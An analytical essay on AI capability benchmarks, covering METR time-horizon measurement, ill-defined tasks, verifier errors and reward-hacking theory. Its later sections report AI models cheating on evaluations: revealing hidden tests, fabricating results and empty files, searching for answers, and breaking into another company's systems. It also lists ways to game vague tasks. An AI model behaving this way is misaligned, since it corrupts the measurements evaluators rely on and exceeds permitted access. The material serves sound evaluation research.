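Having few tasks in part of the time range also makes the measure easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at software work in general.

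### How the analysis changes the result

Even with the same runs, different methods of analysis give different horizons. In March 2026, METR tried several alternatives on the results of Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count all runs on tasks under 15 minutes as passes | 9 hours |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
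| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is odd because extra passes lower the model's horizon. This happens because even strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability. The program therefore fits a flatter curve, which also falls more slowly on long tasks and reaches 50% later. Without the failures, the curve becomes steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles. A mistake in METR's own program had a similar effect by penalizing steep curves. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

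The instructions and solutions for the public tasks are available online, so leaving those tasks out is a test for contamination. The large drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of optimization problem, but under either explanation these five tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the horizon.

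The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are likely to be too long, because tasks often rank among the longest when their times are overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizon changed, and extended the trend back to zero error. It considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%.

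METR ignores failed human attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task is long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

The estimated rate of progress is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. An error that makes every horizon 30% too long doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time (how long it takes for the best horizon to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation.

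Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grew fast under both suites, but the estimated rate depended on the choice of tasks.

### Runs in which the model cheated

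METR also normally counts reward hacking as failure. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much this rule can matter (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

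The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40, when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.

Counting cheating as failure stops a model from getting a longer time horizon by exploiting the verifier. But it can also make a capable model look weak, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

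### Weeks, months and years

On November 20, 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

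The models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate for longer tasks, so the premise needs to be checked again for those tasks. Another flat stretch, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, would make a small improvement look like an enormous jump in the time horizon.

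For much longer projects, it is unclear what the human time even means. METR's version 1.1 tasks are self-contained, and its times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. But most work that takes months involves colleagues, and people learn as they go. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager or one who works alone. It concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involved interacting with a human.

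If a manager reviews a three-year project every week, they can catch a wrong turn after a few days, so the project is closer to 150 one-week tasks, each starting from a corrected position. Without review, a misunderstanding in the first month can spoil everything that follows. A "three-year task" therefore has no definite difficulty until its author specifies who else is involved, how often they give feedback and what they are allowed to correct.

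## Ill-defined tasks and difficulty that comes from missing information

Short tasks can be as ill-defined as three-year projects. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List top customers." An agent can query a sales database in seconds, but "top" could mean the customers who spent the most or the ones who ordered most often. If the verifier accepts only one of these lists, many sensible agents will fail, and the failure rate will make the task look hard even though the work is trivial.

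### What makes a task ill-defined

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, lists six marks of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The problem has a definite criterion for testing a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, as well as the possible moves and any knowledge it might acquire about the problem. If the problem involves the outside world, the representation accurately predicts the effects of every action. All of this takes a practical amount of computation.

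Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria for a well-structured problem. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget that the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2, but nobody has a test for whether a house is right. The possible materials range from wood to ice and camel hides. Plans and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. The architect copes by breaking the problem into fairly well-structured parts, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside.

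Simon concludes that most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. A benchmark author does this preparation by choosing a goal, an environment and a verifier. Much of the dispute over vague benchmark tasks is about how much of it to leave to the agent.

Also in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described the "wicked problems" of public policy, such as crime and poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people describe it differently depending on the solution they have in mind. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and each attempt changes the situation, so nobody can try again from the same starting point. Truly wicked problems can't be used as benchmark tasks, because benchmark tasks must be repeatable.

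Later definitions are broader. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, by the educational software researchers Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, calls a problem ill-defined if its essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, intractable or "open-textured" (with unsettled borderline cases). The solver then has to recharacterize the problem before solving it. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) defines an ill-defined task as one whose goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that no fixed objective standard determines success.

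A benchmark author can make the grading of such a task objective by ignoring the part that needs judgement, but then the score may mean little. IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, includes a request for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The verifier counts the i's and doesn't check whether there is a story. Zhou and Shbita tried a dummy program that answers every request with "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, and the language model GPT-2 scored 19.72. LLM judges can assess the story, but their grades are noisy. On ComplexBench, which relies partly on a judge, scores for identical answers varied by up to 2% when the same judge regraded them.

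### Underspecified, ambiguous, subjective and open-ended

An underspecified task leaves out a requirement that its grading depends on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the "quick pit stops" in a database when the task sets no time limit for "quick". Greater skill with databases would not reveal the missing limit.

An ambiguous task has more than one reasonable reading. A request to filter for "countries in the Middle East" can produce different lists because people draw the region's borders differently. The distinction between ambiguous and underspecified tasks is blurry. A request for "top customers", for example, uses a phrase with two meanings and also lacks a sorting rule. One more sentence from the task's author would resolve either problem.

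Adding sentences to a task description helps less when the task is subjective, meaning success is a matter of judgement. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives "make this game more fun" as a request that Terminal-Bench should reject. The task writer could name the players whose opinion counts, but those players would still have to judge whether the game had become more fun.

An open-ended task has no final correct answer, because its result can always be improved. Speeding up a program is open-ended, but it can be well defined if the instruction specifies the machine, requires unchanged output and states that the score is the runtime. The query-optimize task is underspecified because its verifier applies a runtime threshold that isn't in the instruction. Writing an essay is both open-ended and subjective, which makes essays much harder to grade than program speed.

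### The two-experts test

A task is well specified if its instruction settles what counts as a correct result. Bercovich lists this as one of seven requirements for a good task and offers a rough test, in which two experts read the instruction separately and each write a verifier. If the task is well specified, any result that passes one verifier also passes the other. For "List top customers", one expert might check for the highest spending and the other for the most orders, so the two verifiers would accept different lists.

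A task can fail this test without doing any harm, as in an example from METR's *Research Update* (2025). The task was to add a function to a JavaScript library that performs an action once for each element of a list. The human programmer's function returned nothing and included empty positions, while the agent's returned the original list and skipped empty positions. The instruction doesn't specify either behavior, so two experts could easily write conflicting verifiers. But the project's actual tests didn't check these behaviors, and the agent passed.

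An omission in the instruction makes grading unfair only when the verifier depends on the missing detail. An author who finds such an omission can either add a sentence to the instruction or change the verifier to accept every reasonable choice. Bercovich usually prefers to add the sentence because verifiers are harder to get right. The risk of unfair grading is highest when an author bases the verifier on a single solution. SWE-bench has this problem because it takes its tests from existing projects, and OpenAI points out that these tests often check for one specific change rather than every valid fix.

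The result of the test also depends on who the experts are. When a reviewer complains that a requirement is missing, the author often replies that it is standard in the field. Bercovich borrows a rule from Wikipedia for such disputes and requires the author to cite an authoritative source.

### An ill-defined task can be easy

Whether a task is ill-defined and whether it is hard are separate questions, and all four combinations exist:

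| | Easy for current models | Hard for current models |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Add up a column of numbers | Prove or disprove a long-open conjecture, with a computer checking the proof |
| Ill-defined | Write a cheerful birthday greeting | Design an AI evaluation that researchers find useful |

Simon uses theorem proving as an example of a nearly well-structured problem that is still very hard. A mechanical proof checker provides a definite criterion for whether a proof is correct, but the theorem-proving programs of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems.

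The two properties are somewhat related, because how much computation is practicable depends on the solver. The best move in a chess position is well defined in principle, but no player can calculate it in most positions, so players have to rely on rough estimates of which positions are good. A problem can therefore be well structured for a powerful solver and ill structured for a weak one. For benchmarks, how success is defined matters more than how the solver achieves it. A verifier can easily check whether a chess program won the game, even if the program can never determine whether it found the best move.

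Making the work harder lowers the pass rate, and so does deleting a sentence that the agent needed.

### The argument against withholding information

The case against making tasks hard by leaving things out has four steps:

1. Authors often start with an instruction that lets models succeed, then delete words until the models fail.
2. When someone restores the missing fact, the models succeed again.
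3. The agents had no way to find that fact in the instruction or the environment.
4. Models could therefore do the work all along, and passing the shortened task depended on guessing what the author had deleted.

Bercovich bases his claim about authors' habits on his experience as a reviewer. He gives no count, but he calls tasks that become trivial once properly specified a "huge issue". He says that in many cases, an author and an AI assistant built a working task together and then removed pieces without any evidence that a solver could reconstruct them.

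Pu and colleagues tested the effect of deletion by using a language model to divide instructions into separate pieces of information, such as a threshold or a file name, and then removing one or two pieces. On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task at least once in three attempts. Although the underlying work was the same throughout, it solved only 60.5% with one piece missing and 38.7% with two missing. When it could question a simulated user who knew the missing information, the figures rose to 73.7% and 80.6%. These numbers don't show how often a random deletion would matter, because Pu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the set with variants on which agents had failed every trial.

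The argument is weakest where it assumes that agents could not have found the missing fact. An agent that doesn't know a file's name can often list the folder. Opus 4.5 still solved 91.7% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that had lost some background context (probably about a dozen tasks), compared with 36.7% of those that had lost a constraint such as a limit or a filter. But an author who keeps deleting information until the models fail will stop at a fact that they can't recover, so this method tends to produce the tasks to which the argument applies.

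A model may also pass such a task because it saw the author's solution in training and remembers the missing detail. Passing this way gives no more reason to trust the score than guessing correctly does.

### Too much information and secret information

Adding a page of formatting rules to a vague task can supply the missing information, but it makes the task difficult in a clerical way, and agents fail because they get the answer's format wrong. It is usually better to ask for a simpler output.

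Tasks that ask for many small results have a similar weakness. Bercovich considers an agent that gets 90 parts right and misses five, and asks whether those five are the hard ones. If they are, the task could consist of them alone. He makes an exception for tasks in which handling the parts together is itself the challenge.

Missing information is especially hard to notice when the reference solution uses it, because the task's author already knows the answer. Bercovich describes a task in which the agent has to clean up invoices containing misspelled names. The author's solution matches names by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. But the author also chose the misspellings, and could just as easily have chosen some that this method would miss, so the task is less fair than it looks. Similarly, a reference solution to a code-breaking task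 may contain the key. Such solutions run without errors even if nobody else could find the answer.

Bercovich therefore looks at how a reference solution reaches its result. For a task about diagnosing a fault, a good solution runs commands that reveal the fault before repairing it. If the solution goes straight to the repair, its author may have relied on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

### Finding out why agents fail

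When a task's author and a reviewer disagree about whether the instruction is missing a fact, they can add the fact and run the agents again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, Bercovich concludes that it was testing a one-sentence fact and is weak even if every specialist knows that fact.

The task's author can also check the verifier by temporarily naming the method, adding some hints and running the agents again. If an agent passes with this help, the difficulty lay in choosing the approach, and the verifier is fair to anyone who chooses it. If the agents still fail, the verifier may be rejecting correct results.

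In both checks, a hint can turn failures into passes, yet Bercovich treats this as a bad sign in one case and a good sign in the other. Both readings can be right if agents could have worked out the method given in one hint but not the fact given in the other. An engineer can discover by measurement that a program is slow because it keeps rereading the same file, and choosing to fix that is part of the skill, but no measurement would reveal that the task's author wanted prices rounded down. Before interpreting a new run, an evaluator therefore has to ask where the agent could have found the information in the hint.

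Reviewers can also compare the author's explanation of why a task is hard with what went wrong in the failed runs. Suppose an author says a task is hard because it requires a numerically stable algorithm, but every agent fails on the date format. The failure rate is real, but the explanation is wrong, and Bercovich would change the instruction, the environment or the claim about difficulty.

He also lists warning signs. One is a pass rate that swings widely after a tiny change, such as a small hint or a different version of a software package. Another is several agents arriving at the same wrong answer. They may share a misconception, but the verifier may also be rejecting the most natural reading of the instruction.

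These checks still need human judgement. Bercovich once saw an LLM judge call an instruction insufficient because a test assumed a person was less than three meters tall. The instruction didn't mention a maximum height, but nobody would need to be told.

### The case for vague instructions

People rarely write complete instructions at work, and a colleague who needs them is not much help. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, the standard program for tracking changes to files. The result passed some simple tests, but a closer look showed that it could modify files outside the project folder, a dangerous flaw that the instruction hadn't ruled out.

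By the usual rules of fairness, the tests shouldn't check for this flaw unless the instruction mentions it. But if the instruction lists every danger and special case, the agent only has to follow directions, and nobody finds out whether it would have thought of them itself. The blogger then ran GPT-5.2-Codex a few times, and 75% of those runs had the same flaw. If the instruction had listed the requirement, the flaw probably wouldn't have appeared and the runs would have revealed less about the model.

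Simon's account of problem solving supports this objection. If much of the effort goes into structuring a problem, a benchmark of fully structured tasks leaves out much of the work. Even Bercovich, who wants unambiguous instructions, tells task authors not to spell out everything that might go wrong, because an experienced engineer would know.

A 2025 METR study measured how much automatic tests can miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could accept the whole contribution, including its documentation and its own tests. Four of the 15 runs had passed the maintainers' tests, but none was acceptable as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their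 own, three had inadequate documentation, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

Four runs is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

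They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a 34% approval rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, although the narrow range of task lengths makes both estimates uncertain.

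Unstated requirements explain only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions, but rejected others for breaking something else or failing to fix the reported problem. Stricter tests could catch the last two faults without any change to the instruction. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR suspects that better prompting would solve many of the remaining problems, and newer models may do better.

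Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so experts clearly don't always accept the same results. METR therefore tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests, so strictness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

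### What an agent can infer

The objection is right that benchmarks should test whether agents can work out unstated requirements, but this justifies withholding only what an agent can work out. A project's conventions are visible in its existing code, so a maintainer can fairly expect an agent to follow them. An agent can also infer the danger of modifying files outside the project folder from the program's purpose. But the request for "quick pit stops" doesn't imply a particular number of seconds.

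The blogger's example is debatable. A commenter argued that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a minimal first version, especially without knowing what the program was for, but would be more careful with production code for a large company. The blogger could settle this by adding a sentence to the task about who will use the program. The agent would then have a reason to think about security but would still have to discover the particular danger.

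Wu had to make a similar choice for a plant physiology task, as described in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*. A reviewer asked whether agents were failing the task for the right reason. Wu's AI agent replaced some constants and equations in the reference solution with alternatives, some of which a plant physiologist could defend. The verifier rejected several of the altered solutions. This check takes little effort and approximates the two-experts test, because it shows whether the verifier would accept another expert's answer.

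Wu refused to fix the task by putting the constants and equations in the instruction, because the agent would then only have to write code. Instead, Wu proposed naming the family of models that the solution belongs to, a standard combination of equations for photosynthesis and for the pores through which leaves exchange gas. An agent would still have to find the equations and constants in the literature and make them work together. Wu compares this to an exam, which hides the answer but not the question.

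Pu and colleagues classify omissions by deleting a piece of information from a task and running agents on it several times. If the agents always reach the correct result, the omission is benign, because they could infer what was missing. If they sometimes succeed, it is "divergent". If they always fail, an LLM judge checks whether the deletion has created a different task that the agents did correctly. For example, changing "Find all users between 18 and 34" to "Find all users" leaves nothing to infer. Otherwise, the omission is "outcome-critical", meaning that the agents apparently needed the missing piece.

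This procedure only shows what particular agents inferred. A better agent might find a clue that they overlooked, in which case the task was hard but fair. Constant failure therefore can't prove that a fact is impossible to infer or that a task is broken. To show that the fact could be inferred, someone has to point to where in the instruction, the environment or the published literature an agent could have found it.

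### When asking is the right answer

A competent person who needed a fact and had no way to find it would ask someone. A benchmark that gives the agent nobody to ask rewards lucky guesses instead. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench to reward asking. They took 300 software and database tasks from existing benchmarks and put three to five "blockers" into each, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. For example, one database task asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

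The agent can send questions to a simulated human, a language model that reveals a requirement only if the question is about one of the blockers. The designers tried to make guessing hopeless, and kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to decide for itself what to ask:

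| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these models, current in spring 2026, lacked judgement rather than ability. The drop is very large, but the scoring exaggerates it. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can resolve most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the blockers in the database tasks. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four about 14% of the time. Over three attempts, it does so at least once about 36% of the time, which is close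 to its actual score of 39.3%.

Agents usually have to start work before they can notice what is missing. When Opus could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, it resolved 11% of the blockers. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore miss most of the important ones.

An agent could also find every blocker by asking about everything. To discourage this, Trinh and colleagues report a second score, Ask-F1, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker:

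Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Models can rank differently on Ask-F1 and pass rate. On the software tasks, Opus had the highest pass rate and the lowest Ask-F1. Only 26.3% of its questions on these tasks concerned a blocker, and irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 without making the agent fail. This is a simpler explanation than that of Scale Labs, which publishes the results and attributes such cases to lucky passes.

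Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much time it would waste. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and choosing the wrong one wastes three hours. Guessing then wastes 90 minutes on average, so the agent should ask even if the question takes five minutes of a colleague's time. If the agent is 98% sure of the right reading, guessing wastes less than four minutes on average, so it should proceed without asking.

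Agents already take into account, to some extent, how much a question would disturb the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was available to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs on tasks with missing information, the agent asked the available user 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than when it could not ask. It asked the executive only 124 questions and still gained 16.7 points, about two thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions.

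## Why vague tasks are easy to game

When a task leaves out a requirement and there is nobody to ask, an agent can try to guess what the author wants or look for something the verifier will accept. These aims differ because a verifier can accept a result the author doesn't want (a false pass) or reject one the author does want (a false fail).

If the task is to add up a column of numbers, the verifier can accept the one correct answer and nothing else, so there is nothing to exploit. "List top customers" is harder to grade. The author could accept lists ranked by spending or by number of orders, but one agent will count only this year's sales and another will rank by profit, and the verifier will wrongly fail both. Accepting any list of real customers prevents these false fails, but then ten customers picked at random will pass. One more sentence in the instruction, specifying the ranking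 and the time period, would let the author write a verifier that avoids both errors. Without it, the author can often avoid false fails only by allowing more false passes.

### How wrong verdicts change a score

Let t be the true success rate, meaning the share of runs that produce a wanted result. Let r be the false-fail rate, the share of wanted results that the verifier rejects, and a the false-pass rate, the share of unwanted results that it accepts. A run can pass by succeeding and getting a correct verdict, which happens with probability t(1 − r), or by failing and getting a wrong one, which happens with probability (1 − t)a. Therefore:

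observed pass rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Here are two invented models, both with a false-fail rate of 0.1:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, t | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-pass rate, a | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correct passes, t(1 − r) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| False passes, (1 − t)a | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Model X fails twice as often as Model Y but outranks it because 60% of Model X's failures are marked as passes. If Model Y also had a false-pass rate of 0.6, it would score 0.87 and correctly rank above Model X, although the gap between them would shrink from ten points to three. Error rates that are the same for all models shrink the differences between scores but preserve the ranking, as long as the false-fail and false-pass rates add up to less than 1, while error rates that differ between models can reverse it.

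*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for LLM judges. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge's scores are too high for models whose true success rate is below 75% and too low for models above that, which makes weak and strong models look more alike.

A reversal has also occurred with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better, but one LLM judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind. This happened because the judges made different mistakes on the two models' answers, not because of gaming.

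The true success rate is t = (observed pass rate − a)/(1 − r − a), but finding the false-fail rate r and the false-pass rate a requires checking a sample of each model's results by hand. Suppose an evaluator measures a false-pass rate of 0.2 for Model Y and assumes that it also holds for Model X. Model X's corrected score is then 0.91, still ahead of Model Y's 0.90. In Fiedler's biology test, this kind of shortcut made matters worse and put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. A model that games a benchmark has an unusually high false-pass rate, so error rates measured on a model that doesn't game it can't correct its score.

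### Goodhart's law

A verifier can work well when its author tests it but badly once people or models try to score well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

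*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which are easy to see in benchmarks. In the "regressional" form, the measure is an imperfect proxy for the goal. A basketball team that selects players by height alone will get tall players but not the best ones. In the "extremal" form, selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which the measure used to work. A test suite may separate good patches from bad ones when people write them in the ordinary way, but not when an agent shapes them to pass the tests.

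How much harm comes from optimizing a flawed measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak, and results that score high are still good, though not as good as they look. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher measured value can go with a worse true value among the top results. Small, scattered grading mistakes resemble the first case, while a single loophole that earns full marks is closer to the second. The comparison is loose because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

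### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is safe to optimize a substitute for the real goal. They compare a true reward with a proxy reward. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

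J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Models X and Y are such a pair, since the author would prefer Y and the benchmark puts X first.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable proxies with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at one point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must either clean each room or leave it as it is, because switching from one choice to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner.

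The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic earns one point under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the owner's reward, so the proxy favors the policy that is worse for the owner.

The main theorem generalizes this. If an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a narrow range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies doesn't change this. If the agent instead chooses from a finite list of policies, some proxy always differs from the true reward and still can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the result for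 finite lists also requires a technical condition that excludes lists whose policies differ only along a single line of behavior.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover language models, so applying it to benchmarks takes some care. It assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A language model agent meets these assumptions if "situation" means everything in the run so far and runs have a maximum length. But the theorem also requires that the agent can adjust its behavior in each situation independently. A language model can't, because its fixed number of weights determines its behavior in vastly more situations than there are weights. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies outside the theorem's scope are hackable and others are not.

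"Hackable" is also a weak claim, because it means only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which requires the proxy to track the true reward under an agent's ordinary behavior. Reward hacking then occurs when pursuing the proxy leads to a worse true result than the ordinary behavior did.

The most useful part of the theorem for a benchmark author is its exception, that a verifier can't be hacked if it always agrees with the author's ranking. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this. When a task is vague, its author can't show that a verifier agrees with their ranking, because they haven't decided on one.

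### Four ways to exploit a vague task

The simplest way to game a vague task is to satisfy the rules that a program can check and ignore everything else. A dummy program that always answers "AAA" did this on IFEval. Zhou and Shbita report that it earned most of its points on rules about length, letter frequency and keywords, rather than on rules that depend on content.

Agents can do the same with much larger tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task with five steps, from preparing data to training and evaluating a model. The automatic check looked for a model file and a report with three numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed. Only a separate grader, which recomputed the results on hidden data, detected the fabrication.

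Another way to game a benchmark is to train on tasks that look like it. Tulu 3, a published collection of training data and methods, includes an instruction-following dataset with the same structure as IFEval. Zhou and Shbita warn that a model trained this way may do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of rules. They also cite a study in which reordering or rephrasing the instructions cut IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. The pass rate does not reveal this weakness, because every verdict can be correct. The mistake is to conclude that a model follows instructions well in general because it follows the few kinds in IFEval.

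When an LLM judge grades a subjective task, its own preferences replace the missing criteria, and a model can score higher by catering to them. Even random errors are exploitable. If a judge accepts a bad essay 20% of the time, an agent that can submit five versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the verdicts are independent. In training, each mistaken pass rewards whatever the essay happened to contain. Fiedler's biology test shows that a judge can treat two models' answers very differently, but it did not examine whether models learn to write for the judge.

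Finally, an agent that can run commands may be able to find the stored answers or change what the verifier measures. Vague instructions contribute to this because they rarely say which parts of the environment are off limits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately left this open in a word-guessing game. Their instruction gives the rules and mentions that the agent can use a file system, but it doesn't forbid reading files that might contain the answer. In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

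### Gaming by the model, in training and in reporting

NIST judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This definition is sensible for measurement because a misunderstanding distorts a score as much as a deliberate trick does. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalizing models that follow the intent of the instructions. But the definition doesn't distinguish who gamed the task, and the remedy depends on that.

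If a model games a task during a run, evaluators can find evidence in the record of its actions. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

Gaming through training happens before the test, so a model can show no sign of cheating during the run. Training can also produce a habit of cheating that appears later. Thaman compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples, exploited openings in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This fits the theory that false passes in training teach models to look for more of them, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) argues for the same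 theory based on finished models, without observing their training.

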